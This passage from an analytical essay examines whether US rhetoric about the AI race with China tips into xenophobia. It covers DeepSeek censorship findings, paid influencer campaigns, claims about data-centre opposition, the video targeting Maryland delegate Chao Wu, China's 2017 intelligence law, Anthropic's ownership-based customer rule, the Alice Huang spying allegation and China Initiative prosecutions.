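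Much of the criticism of DeepSeek was also about the product. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares the model with one of OpenAI's, cites a congressional committee's finding that DeepSeek suppresses or alters politically sensitive content, in line with Communist Party censorship, without telling users. Anyone can check this by asking both models the same questions. Americans who avoid DeepSeek for that reason aren't relying on a trope, though those who avoid it only because Chinese people made it may be. News coverage was milder overall than the most quoted reactions suggest. In one sentiment analysis, Western articles about DeepSeek were more negative than Chinese ones, but most of the coverage on both sides was neutral.

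### Paid influencers and data centres

American companies also have a financial reason to talk about China. In 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group with tech industry backers, was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged them to discuss risks to jobs, data privacy and national security. The political fund Leading the Future had already used a similar message when it started in August 2025 with support from OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025).

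Executives had used the same argument for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that if it restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors. Transformer also found that OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it for every policy proposal, including looser copyright rules. The simplest explanation is that companies talk about China because it persuades policymakers in Washington. Critics can reply, perhaps correctly, that it does so because Americans are already prone to fear China, so a commercial motive and a racial trope are compatible. But China is also the only other country whose AI companies come close to the American ones. An advertisement about losing the AI race to Brazil would be unconvincing whatever Americans thought of Brazilians. The campaign's reported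 themes of jobs, privacy and security also contain no racial imagery, so although it is good evidence of paid hawkish framing, it does little to support the Yellow Techno-Peril argument.

The claim that China is behind American opposition to data centres is a harder case. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality, was the lead investor in Stratos, a data centre planned for 40,000 acres in Utah. When residents protested in May 2026, he said he had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government, and named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies. According to the nonprofit's communications director, he spoke of millions of dollars from the Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in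 the past decade. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence", and he now faces a defamation suit (Richards, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, 2026).

Others made the same claim more cautiously. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money", and a House committee asked the FBI for a briefing. There is a little truth in the claim. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, whose operators posed as Americans and posted comics about rising electricity prices. OpenAI saw no sign that they had influenced the debate. In August the social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. Walker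 (2026) reported this under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which goes well beyond the finding. The same article cites a survey in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

Researchers who looked for a larger operation did not find one. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much", though he couldn't rule out secret payments. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) reviewed the main reports and found ineffective bot farms, critical articles in Chinese state media, and a billionaire aligned with the Communist Party who funds fringe American groups. In one or two places, those groups and many angry residents had helped block a project. Richards adds that most of the foreign posts in the best-known analysis, by the company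 Alethea, simply repeated American journalism.

So the claim is badly exaggerated, but it doesn't fit McInerney's argument very well. O'Leary accused people because they had opposed his project or worked for groups that did, and nothing in the reporting suggests he chose them for their ancestry. Alethea's report covered Russian and Iranian activity too. The accusation looks more like the anti-communism of the 1950s, which mostly targeted people for their politics. Alliance for a Better Utah seems to have understood it that way, since its fundraising video mocking O'Leary displayed a hammer and sickle.

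OpenAI's report also describes a separate effort in which the same operators, who worked for Chinese government clients, posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States. They pretended to be workers, students and mothers to encourage criticism of American policy. This gives Americans a reason to doubt some anonymous accounts, but not to doubt actual immigrants. It also shows that American hawks aren't the only people who blur the line between the Chinese state and the diaspora.

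### Suspicion of individuals

AI race rhetoric has also affected how Americans describe individual Chinese people. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reported that conservative critics accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Whether that was unfair depends on the scientists' positions, since prominent Chinese academics often advise the government. Sanders's critics might also have objected to a panel with Russian government advisers.

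The case of Chao Wu is much less ambiguous. Wu, a Democratic member of Maryland's House of Delegates, was born in Hubei province and came to Maryland in 2003 for a doctorate in engineering. In 2025 he sponsored a bill that would have required developers of generative AI to disclose what data they trained their systems on. It died in committee. On 30 April 2026 two Republican delegates, Mark Fisher and Brian Chisholm, posted a 13-minute video in which they called Wu's bill the "dumbest bill in America" and accused him of spying for China. Chisholm said China could not defeat America with tanks, "so they send in spies — people like Chao Wu", and that the present fight was over "who can get the intelligence faster". The Daily Record's *Racist video of MD delegates sparks call for apology* (2026) has the fullest account.

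Fisher and Chisholm made one argument about the bill itself, that it would have forced companies to publish trade secrets. Their other arguments were about Wu. As a student he had led his university's chapter of the Chinese Students and Scholars Association, which the State Department has said Beijing set up to monitor Chinese students abroad. Wu says he held the post for a year and helped new arrivals find housing and register for classes. A link to such a group could justify a question, but it is far from evidence of espionage. The two delegates also cited his past work for an aerospace contractor, and Fisher argued that an immigrant from a communist country who registers as a Democrat is probably a "Chicom", a derogatory term for a Chinese communist. They mocked his accent and, according to The Banner, found it "sketchy" that he uses a Mac.

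This is what McInerney means by treating a Chinese American as an extension of the state, and here the subject really is AI policy. The bill had eight cosponsors, and Maryland Matters' *Md. lawmakers condemn 'deeply offensive,' 'racist' video targeting immigrant delegate* notes that the video doesn't mention them. If the bill were a plot to pass American secrets to Beijing, all eight would be implicated too. The comparison isn't perfect, because a bill's main sponsor is the obvious target, and one of the cosponsors the video left out, Lily Qi, was also born in China. But the video combines the accent with the spying accusation, which makes it hard to read as innocent.

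Late in the video, Fisher offered an "important caveat" that being Asian doesn't make someone a Chinese communist, then kept implying that Wu worked for China. Jason Buckel, the Republican leader in the House, said he had no reason to believe the accusation and that his party had no place for prejudice against Asian Americans. He also said he didn't believe Fisher and Chisholm were racist. McInerney argues that the two men's private feelings matter little, because they used the image of the permanent foreigner and Wu suffered the consequences either way. Wu called the comments racist and connected them with the Chinese Exclusion Act and the long treatment of Asian Americans as "perpetual foreigners".

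The AI race's contribution is less clear. The legislature's Asian American and Pacific Islander Caucus blamed escalating tension between the United States and China, of which AI is only one part, and Fisher and Chisholm cited evidence about a student group and defence work. Fisher and Chisholm were also two members of a chamber of 141, and their own party's leader rejected the accusation. Wood (2026), in *Lawmakers raising money to defeat Republicans who mocked China-born colleague*, reported that a group supporting Asian American and Pacific Islander Democrats had raised more than $60,000 by October.

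## Telling criticism of the Chinese state from xenophobia

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the Chinese government and Chinese people are different. Even Mark Fisher said so, late in the video in which he accused Chao Wu of spying. But people tend to lose the distinction in ordinary sentences with "China" as the subject.

In writing about AI, "China" can mean at least six things. It can mean the Communist Party, which has about 100 million members, roughly one Chinese person in fourteen, and whose top leaders make the important decisions. It can mean the government, whose ministries, provinces and cities carry out those decisions and often compete with each other, or the military, which formally answers to the Party. It can also mean Chinese companies, which range from state-owned banks to private AI developers such as DeepSeek. Finally, it can mean the country's 1.4 billion citizens,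 who can't vote their leaders out, or the diaspora, people of Chinese descent who live abroad. Many people in the diaspora are citizens of other countries, and some come from families that never lived under the People's Republic.

### One sentence about chips

In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, wrote in its newsletter that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access", and listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in a domestic chip industry. An AI safety researcher who otherwise admired the newsletter objected in an email to the Center, which he later published. He thought the sentence was false and asked who this "China" was that had done all three things for a single purpose.

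He went on to replace "China" with more exact words, which changes what the sentence claims:

| What "China" could mean | What the sentence then claims | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Officials smuggled chips, bought permitted ones and funded factories | Only in part |
| The government, indirectly | Officials let companies get chips because they expect to take over the results | Possibly, but the writer would have to show it |
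| The Chinese economy | A whole economy made "efforts" | Not literally, since an economy has no plans |
| People and organisations in China | Various people did various things to get chips | Yes |

The researcher called the first of these readings plainly false, which goes too far. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into domestic chip-making through a national investment fund set up in 2014, so one of the three efforts was state policy. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance bought chips Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limit. Traders and small firms did most of the smuggling, although Reuters later found military bodies and state-run institutes among the buyers of restricted chips. The Center could have written, more accurately and in slightly fewer words, that the Chinese government was subsidising chip-making, Chinese companies were buying the best chips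 the rules allowed, and smugglers were bringing in others.

He also objected to the newsletter's claim that the two countries had been competing for these chips for years. He thought the competition was between companies, and that Google cared much more about Microsoft's supply than about Alibaba's because Google and Microsoft sell to the same customers. He feared that writing about each country as a single agent encourages an us-versus-them mindset and makes people overlook agreements that would benefit both. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence that such wording changes what readers think.

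Some people who replied to him online agreed about the wording. One pointed out that American readers who see "the US decided" can imagine the quarrels between agencies and parties behind the decision, but most can't do the same for China. The same person thought he had underrated the role of governments. American military and space programmes bought many of the early semiconductors, and Taiwan's government put up half the money to start TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips. The researcher answered that he had meant only that governments had so far been mostly passive in AI, apart from broad economic measures such as export controls. That was a reasonable description of 2023, but it is less accurate now that both governments have made AI a national priority.

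Another reply defended talk of an "American lead" as ordinary shorthand. Companies pay taxes and hire people mainly in their home country, obey its regulators and would be useful to it in a war, so people reasonably expect a country to gain from its companies' success. This is a good defence of "lead", but it doesn't justify the sentence about smuggling, because smuggling is a deliberate act and has to be attributed to whoever did it.

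The most hawkish reply imagined that General Electric had developed nuclear fission without the government. The commenter argued that the US government would eventually have had to take over, and that each superpower must assume the other will do the same with AI. If that is right, it matters less which Chinese company has the chips today. But this is a prediction about what governments will do, and a writer who relies on it should state it rather than leave it implicit in the word "China".

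### Where the Party and companies overlap

A better argument for treating "China" as one actor is that the Party has deliberately made it hard to separate private companies from the state. It expects private companies with three or more Party members to set up a Party cell. State bodies hold small stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which can give officials a board seat or a say over content. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Chinese executives know they have a lot to lose by defying the authorities.

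Hawks most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. *No, New York Times* (Clarke, 2026) is a useful account of it by a scholar of Chinese law. Article 7 obliges citizens and organisations, including companies, to assist in national intelligence work. Article 12 lets intelligence departments set up cooperative relationships with any person or organisation, and Article 14 lets them require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation".

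The law is much vaguer about what happens to someone who refuses. It sets no penalty for breaking Article 7. Article 28 allows up to fifteen days of detention for preventing intelligence officers from doing their work, but the Chinese word for "preventing" can also mean "obstructing", so it is unclear whether a simple refusal counts. Jeremy Daum, another specialist Clarke quotes, looked at the rules for an earlier counter-espionage law, which let officials punish a failure to help only if it amounted to intentional obstruction or involved violence or threats.

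Neither scholar thinks this gap protects anyone. The Chinese state can threaten people without any legal basis, and the courts are unlikely to stop it. Hawks are therefore right about the state's power over people inside China, but they overstate how much of it comes from the 2017 law. If Beijing repealed the law, a Chinese company would be in nearly the same position.

A foreign customer should assume that a Chinese supplier could not refuse a serious demand from the state for the data it holds, whatever its managers want. This is a good reason to keep Chinese suppliers out of sensitive networks, even without proof that a particular company has spied, because the concern is what the state could force it to do. That concern depends on what the company can access, and is much greater for a telephone network than for a chatbot that someone uses for recipes.

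It doesn't follow that every Chinese company already works for the state or always obeys it. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a government-backed credit-scoring company. Companies probably have less room to refuse a security agency, but the example shows that "China" can include companies and state-backed bodies that disagree about data.

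Europeans have applied similar reasoning to American companies. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because American intelligence agencies could access the data and Europeans had too little legal protection. Hardly anyone took the ruling as a judgement on Americans as people, which shows that one can treat a country's companies as exposed to its intelligence agencies without suspecting its citizens. The two cases aren't equivalent, since American companies can challenge government demands in independent courts and sometimes win.

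Much less follows about individuals. If all Chinese citizens have a duty to help, that duty doesn't help identify which of them are spying. Clarke calls the idea that every citizen is in fact cooperating "preposterous". Some people are more exposed to pressure than others, for instance because the police can threaten their parents in China, and an employer filling a very sensitive post might reasonably ask about this. American officials who grant security clearances already ask applicants about relatives in any foreign country.

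The argument from the 2017 law fails for emigrants who have become citizens elsewhere, because the law's duty applies to Chinese citizens. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and chooses another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. The duty never covered the American-born children of immigrants. Chinese officials still put pressure on emigrants, often through their families, but being a possible victim of that pressure doesn't by itself make someone a suspect.

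FBI director Christopher Wray ignored these distinctions in February 2018 when he described China as a "whole-of-society threat." The Senate Intelligence Committee had asked him about Chinese students, and he spoke of professors, scientists and students who collect information for Beijing. Chinese intelligence does use people who aren't professional spies, but a society includes everyone in it, so his phrase also makes a threat of the students nobody recruited. He could have told the senators more by saying that the Chinese state sometimes uses civilians to collect technology.

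In a July 2020 speech, Wray himself drew the distinction, saying that the threat was not about the Chinese people and "certainly not about Chinese Americans". By then the phrase had circulated for more than two years, and the Justice Department had started the China Initiative, whose prosecutions of academics are the main evidence on profiling.

### Four questions to ask of a claim

Congresswoman Ilhan Omar wanted to separate "justified criticisms of the Chinese government's human rights record" from a Cold War mentality that makes China a scapegoat and demonises Chinese Americans. New America's *What America's Fear of China Really Says About Us* (2021) quotes her and tries to make the distinction more exact. It argues that criticism over the Uyghurs, Hong Kong or Taiwan is unlikely to feed racism, because American racists rarely identify with the victims. It considers stories about China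 as a threat to the United States more dangerous, because they present China as the source of problems in Americans' own lives. CPDCS's *How China threat narratives feed anti-Asian racism and how to fight back* also distinguishes inflated threat narratives from legitimate criticism.

The evidence for this comes mostly from the pandemic. New America cites a study that found a jump in anti-Asian language on Twitter after Donald Trump began to speak of the "Chinese virus". It also cites 9,081 incidents that people reported to the campaign Stop AAPI Hate between March 2020 and June 2021. The Twitter finding suggests that leaders' words can encourage anti-Asian language. The incident count is harder to interpret, because people report more as a campaign becomes better known. Neither measures the effect of politicians' warnings about Chinese AI.

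Dividing claims by topic also works badly for AI. "Chinese military hackers stole this company's model" is a claim about a threat to Americans, and it may be true. It is better to ask four questions of any claim, whatever its topic:

- Does the speaker name the actor, such as a ministry, a company or a person?
- Is there evidence about that actor, as opposed to evidence about China in general?
- Would the speaker judge the same conduct by another state in the same way?
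- Does suspicion pass to other people because of their ancestry?

A bad answer to each question indicates a different fault. A speaker who names no actor is vague, which is a fault but not a prejudice. Sam Altman's claim about an "AGI Manhattan Project" was poorly supported, but it named the Chinese government and accused nobody because of their ancestry. Someone who condemns surveillance in China and excuses it at home is applying a double standard, perhaps out of simple nationalism. Only the question about ancestry is enough on its own to identify xenophobia, or more exactly racism, because it concerns how people are treated for their ancestry rather than for anything they have done.

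All four questions can give misleading answers. A speaker may say "the Communist Party" and mean anyone who looks Chinese, as Fisher did when he used "Chicom" for an immigrant Democrat. Governments can't always publish evidence from spies, so outsiders may have to judge a claim by how precise it is and whether officials have brought charges based on it. The result of comparing China with another state depends on which state one picks. Americans would forgive France for much that they would not forgive Russia, for reasons unrelated to race, so Russia is usually the fairer comparison.

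Rules based on nationality, such as Senator Cotton's visa bill, are also hard to classify as either criticism of the Chinese state or xenophobia. They take little account of evidence about the individual, but one can object strongly to that without calling it racist.

### Surveillance of Uyghurs and its American suppliers

The surveillance of Uyghurs is the clearest example of Chinese government conduct that people can condemn without xenophobia. Since about 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, have detained, by common estimates, a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the region and found that officers used it to investigate people for things like using too much electricity. In 2020, the research group IPVM published a Huawei document about a test of Megvii face-recognition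 software that could alert police when a camera detected a Uyghur face. Huawei replied that this was only a test.

The evidence here is about specific, named actors. Most people who condemn this system would condemn it anywhere. They can check their consistency against American cases such as the New York police's secret monitoring of Muslims after 2001, which also selected people by religion, though it was far smaller and involved no mass detention. The question about ancestry is unusual here because most of the victims are themselves Chinese citizens, and a writer who says that "the Chinese" accept surveillance leaves them out.

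American companies supplied some of the technology. The New York Times reported in 2020 that a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, analysed surveillance footage with chips from Intel and Nvidia. Both companies said they had been unaware of any misuse. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance firms. The police and the officials who command them are still the most responsible for the detentions. But these sales make it hard to describe the matter as a contest between oppressive Chinese AI and liberating American AI. A writer who names Huawei and Megvii but leaves out Intel and Nvidia is applying different standards to similar conduct.

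### Anthropic's limits on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to offer its models inside China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve. This meant that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer use Anthropic's models. Anthropic argued that the law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also feared that they would use its models to serve foreign militaries or to improve their own AI.

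The rule applies based on ownership and doesn't require evidence that any particular customer has done something wrong. That is acceptable if the worry is what a government could force a company to do, and the scholars of the intelligence law agree that Beijing has that power. But it also means the rule shuts out a harmless game studio along with a military supplier.

Anthropic's rule against companies controlled from China also covers those controlled from Russia, Iran and North Korea, which is a point in its favour. However, Anthropic explained the rule partly as a restriction on authoritarian regions, yet it does business in some countries that aren't democracies, such as the United Arab Emirates, so the rule is less consistent than that language suggests. China differs from these countries because it is a rival of the United States with strong AI companies, some of which compete with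 Anthropic. The rule therefore serves Anthropic's commercial interest as well as its stated concern for security. Safety advocates disagree about whether it would be worse for a Chinese company to build AGI first, but the rule can be reasonable or unreasonable whoever is right.

The rule does not single people out by ancestry. It does not apply to a Chinese engineer at a German company or to a Chinese American's business in California, and a German investor in a Shanghai-based company would get no exemption for being German. Critics can fairly call the policy overbroad or self-interested, but it isn't xenophobic. It would become xenophobic if an Anthropic salesperson began to turn away customers with Chinese surnames to avoid checking who owned their companies.

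### The allegation against Alice Huang

The spying allegation against Alice Huang is a harder case, because much of the evidence is secret and the facts are still changing. Huang is a Chinese businesswoman who ran Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power and bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips. She had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American officials believed she was a spy. *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026) summarises the claim that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to find out about Jensen Huang and to influence his views on selling chips to Chinese firms.

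A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the report groundless and "nothing more than an attempt to smear China", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Any government would probably deny such a claim, so the denial is weak evidence either way. The alleged spy's location is also weak evidence. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) cites unnamed people who said she was living in the capital with the knowledge of security officials. Those officials might be protecting an agent, or watching a citizen at the centre of an embarrassing scandal.

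As of 6 December 2026, prosecutors had not charged Alice Huang with any crime. CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) reports an inquiry into whether she broke the laws on foreign agents, separate from an existing one into whether AI technology reached China illegally. In November the Justice Department had not concluded that she was a spy, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy* (2026). Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026), which relies on other outlets' reporting, has the fullest summary of what officials have said. Intelligence officials told congressional staff that she had been in contact with an officer of the ministry since at least spring 2025, but that they had no evidence the ministry told her to begin the affair. Singapore found that she had misrepresented her role at Megaspeed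 and barred her from returning, but it did not investigate her for espionage.

This evidence concerns one woman's conduct and justifies an investigation. Jensen Huang told senators that he never believed she was a spy and gave her no sensitive data, but he admitted leaving his electronic devices with her. American officials would surely investigate a Russian executive who had the same access and was in contact with Russian intelligence. But the evidence isn't proof that she is a spy. Business people in China may have many reasons to talk to security officials, including being unable to refuse, and the public hasn't seen what the two discussed. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that many of the inquiries assume she is a spy, which he called "an assumption that should not be made".

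CIA director John Ratcliffe gave a much worse argument on 5 December. He said his agency had found security concerns and passed the case to domestic law enforcement, which is a claim about her in particular. But he also said that "any Chinese national is subject to Chinese law" and must share information with the intelligence services. The New York Times wrote that he had "broadly confirmed" her ties to Chinese intelligence. Clarke rightly objects that, if so, he had confirmed the same about every Chinese citizen, and this objection holds whether or not she turns out to be a spy.

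Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible 'Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy' Spin*, thinks the doubters are naive. He argues that if Huang had never endangered national security, Ratcliffe would have had little reason to discuss her with the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence. That suggests the CIA took the matter seriously, but we can't tell from it what the agency found, and a day later Blanche, who oversees the prosecutors, was still warning against concluding that she was a spy. Wilkins (2026), in *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People*, sometimes makes the opposite mistake. He is right that earlier false accusations against Chinese-origin scientists are a reason to demand evidence. But they don't show that this accusation is false, and he moves quickly from those cases to "xenophobic hysteria".

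Suspicion has also spread to people with no connection to the case. ABC News' *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (2026) quotes April Moh, a marketing executive and a board member of the civil rights group Stand with Asian Americans. She said that colleagues had questioned women in technology about laptop security when they visited China, and that someone had jokingly asked one woman whether she was a spy. People online also shared a collage of chief executives with their Asian partners. KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* (2026) describes similar worries in the industry. These few anecdotes don't show how common such suspicion is, and asking about laptops may be ordinary security practice if everyone who travels to China is asked. Security practice doesn't explain the collage, whose subjects had nothing in common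 with Alice Huang except being Asian women with powerful partners.

The old stereotype of the Asian seductress or spy is more specific than the Yellow Peril, and it helps explain why the jokes about Alice Huang came so quickly. In 1875, seven years before the Chinese Exclusion Act, Congress passed the Page Act, which barred women from "any Oriental country" from coming to work as prostitutes. May-lee Chai, a writer who has studied this history, told the Associated Press that Americans presumed Chinese women were untrustworthy and would harm white men. By the early twentieth century, the seductress or spy had become a stock character in Hollywood. A reporter can cover the investigation of Huang without drawing on this stereotype.

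### Whether talk of racism protects Beijing

Some hawks reply that critics who see racism everywhere help the Communist Party. This reply has some merit. At talks in Alaska in March 2021, China's senior diplomat Yang Jiechi answered American criticism on human rights partly by bringing up Black Lives Matter. The fake immigrant accounts that OpenAI described in 2026 show that people working for Chinese government clients also see Asian American grievances as useful. A writer who fears being accused of racism might well leave out something true about Xinjiang.

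The Party has another reason to like the confusion, because it claims to speak for the whole nation. Chinese officials regularly accuse foreign critics of hurting the feelings of the Chinese people. When the spokesman accused The New York Times of smearing "China", he was responding to a report about one ministry and one woman. A critic who treats every attack on the Party as an attack on Chinese people accepts the Party's claim, as does a hawk who treats every Chinese person as the Party's agent.

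Many of Beijing's strongest critics come from China or from places it governs. They have the most to lose when people dismiss criticism of the Chinese state as xenophobia, or treat anyone from China as a representative of the state. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur lawyer in the United States, has campaigned for years for her brother Ekpar, a technology entrepreneur. He was detained in 2016, weeks after returning from a State Department visitors' programme, and she later learned that he had been sentenced to fifteen years. If Americans had treated him as a representative of "China" in technology, they would have identified him with the government that imprisoned him.

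Exiles from Hong Kong tell Americans that the Chinese state pursues its critics abroad. In 2023 the city's police offered rewards of one million Hong Kong dollars for information leading to the arrest of overseas activists, including Nathan Law, a former legislator living in Britain, and Joey Siu, an American citizen. That year American prosecutors charged two men with running an undeclared Chinese police station in Manhattan, and one later pleaded guilty. Exiles need governments to investigate such operations and to distinguish exiles from the people threatening them, which investigators can't do by looking at ancestry.

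Chinese dissidents disagree about how hawkish to be. Chen Guangcheng, a blind legal activist who escaped from house arrest in 2012, spoke at the Republican convention in 2020 and urged other countries to support Trump against the Party. Other dissidents opposed Trump. A writer who quotes only one side as the voice of the Chinese people repeats the Party's mistake of treating them as if they had a single view.

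In a July 2020 speech, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, mixed criticism of the Chinese state with remarks that invited suspicion of Chinese people. New America criticises the speech for its almost apocalyptic warning that Americans' grandchildren might live "at the mercy of the Chinese Communist Party". With the dissidents Wang Dan and Wei Jingsheng in his audience, Pompeo also said that the Party lied when it claimed to speak for 1.4 billion people, which is a good example of criticism aimed at the state. He then complained that too many Chinese students and employees came to steal American intellectual property, without saying how many or how he knew.

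Judging by the public record, accusations of racism don't seem to have silenced criticism of Beijing in Congress. In December 2021, after a year of intense discussion of anti-Asian violence, Congress passed a law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour almost without opposition. Some academics or journalists may still hold back for fear of being called racist, and this would be hard to detect. The remedy would be to accuse people of racism only when their words warrant it, because a false charge makes later true ones easier to dismiss.

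### Guidance for writers

Writers can avoid most of these problems by using the narrowest name that the evidence supports. "China" is fine for the formal acts of a state, such as signing a treaty or passing a law, just as "France" would be. It is a poor word for the particular people or groups behind a theft, a smuggling operation or a research breakthrough. If investigators know only that an attack came from computers in China, writers can accurately say "hackers in China" but can't yet say "China hacked". The researcher who objected to the chip newsletter also warns writers to be most careful when a phrase about a rival country comes easily.

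Writers who cite China's 2017 intelligence law should include a sentence explaining it. The law supports the claim that the government could force a company to hand over data, but not the claim that a particular engineer is probably handing it over. Writers who report an accusation against a person should say who is making it, whether prosecutors have charged anyone, and how the accused has responded.

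McInerney's criticisms of AI race coverage suggest further habits for writers. They should look to institutions to explain policies before appealing to national character. They should also hold the United States to the values they invoke, for instance by mentioning the American suppliers in a story about Chinese surveillance. Critics of "arms race" language should consider its effects on people of Chinese descent as well as on AI safety.

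Headlines are part of the problem. Many news organisations called the Nvidia story a "spy scandal", while their articles reported that officials had not established that anyone was a spy. A headline such as "US investigates whether Nvidia customer worked for Chinese intelligence" is less exciting, but it will still be accurate if the investigation clears the customer.

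## The China Initiative and the evidence of racial profiling

The China Initiative was the Justice Department's programme against economic espionage and other crimes that the department linked to the Chinese state. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Lewis, in *Criminalizing China*, quotes Attorney General Jeff Sessions's speech launching the programme, in which he said that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "enough is enough".

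Sessions was responding to a real problem. In November 2021 a Cincinnati jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. Prosecutors also charged nine people over Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese government campaign to force certain Chinese nationals abroad to return. Olsen (2022) says in *Countering Nation-State Threats* that Chinese officials brought one victim's elderly father to the United States to warn the victim that his family would suffer if he stayed. Hardly any critics of the programme object to cases like these.

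### From trade secrets to grant forms

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents. Sessions wanted more cases of this kind, but Thorp (2022) recalls in *The China Initiative must end* that from the start Sessions also named universities as targets of Chinese spying. Universities have few trade secrets, because academics build their careers by publishing what they find. Only 3 percent of cases under the act between 1996 and 2020 alleged theft from research institutions, according to *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), a study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans.

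Prosecutors who wanted to bring cases against academics therefore turned to grant paperwork. Scientists who apply for federal grants usually have to list their other posts and funding, so that agencies can spot conflicts of interest and avoid paying twice for the same work. Prosecutors began to treat an omitted Chinese post or grant as fraud or a false statement. Such omissions can matter, since some contracts from the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme that recruits scientists from abroad, contained secrecy clauses, according to a Senate subcommittee in 2019.

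Three reporters at MIT Technology Review, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao, documented the China Initiative's shift toward research disclosure cases in December 2021. The Justice Department had never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so they built a database from its announcements and from court records. They counted 77 cases with 148 individual defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. None of the cases from 2018 concerned research disclosure, but 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020 did.

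About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by then. Many of the other cases were still open, some of them against people in China whom American police could not arrest, so the lack of a conviction doesn't mean that the rest were innocent. The department's list was unreliable. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, officials removed 39 defendants from it.

Investigations far outnumbered prosecutions. Lewis quotes FBI director Christopher Wray, who cited about a thousand investigations into attempted theft of American technology in February 2020, and more than 2,000 that "link back to the Chinese government" in June. She calls this a marked increase, but the June figure covers a broader category, so the number of theft investigations may hardly have changed.

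Some officials wanted the prosecutions to frighten people. Andrew Lelling, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts and a member of the programme's steering committee, welcomed the effect that official letters asking about scientists' foreign ties had on universities. Kim quotes him as saying that "you want a little bit of fear out there" to make people see the size of the problem.

### Anming Hu, Franklin Tao and Gang Chen

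Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, studied nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. In 2018 an FBI agent came across Chinese material about him online, ran it through Google Translate and concluded that he belonged to a Chinese talent programme. Wilkins recounts that the FBI followed Hu for nearly two years and found no spying. Prosecutors charged him anyway in February 2020, with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They alleged that he had hidden a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which by law may not fund certain kinds of collaboration with China.

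At Hu's trial in June 2021, the agent admitted that he had given the university false information about Hu. The jury deadlocked. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but in September the judge acquitted Hu of all six charges, ruling that no reasonable jury could find that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university had dismissed Hu, and took him back in 2022. He told *Nature* that he had lost two years of his life.

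Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was one of the first academics the FBI arrested under the programme, in August 2019. Suspicion began when a visiting scholar, after quarrelling with him over authorship of a paper and demanding money, sent the FBI anonymous tips that he was a spy. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but they accused him of hiding a job at Fuzhou University in China, and in April 2022 a jury convicted him on four counts. Robitzski's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* reports that a judge reversed three of the convictions that September. In July 2024 an appeals court threw out the remaining conviction.

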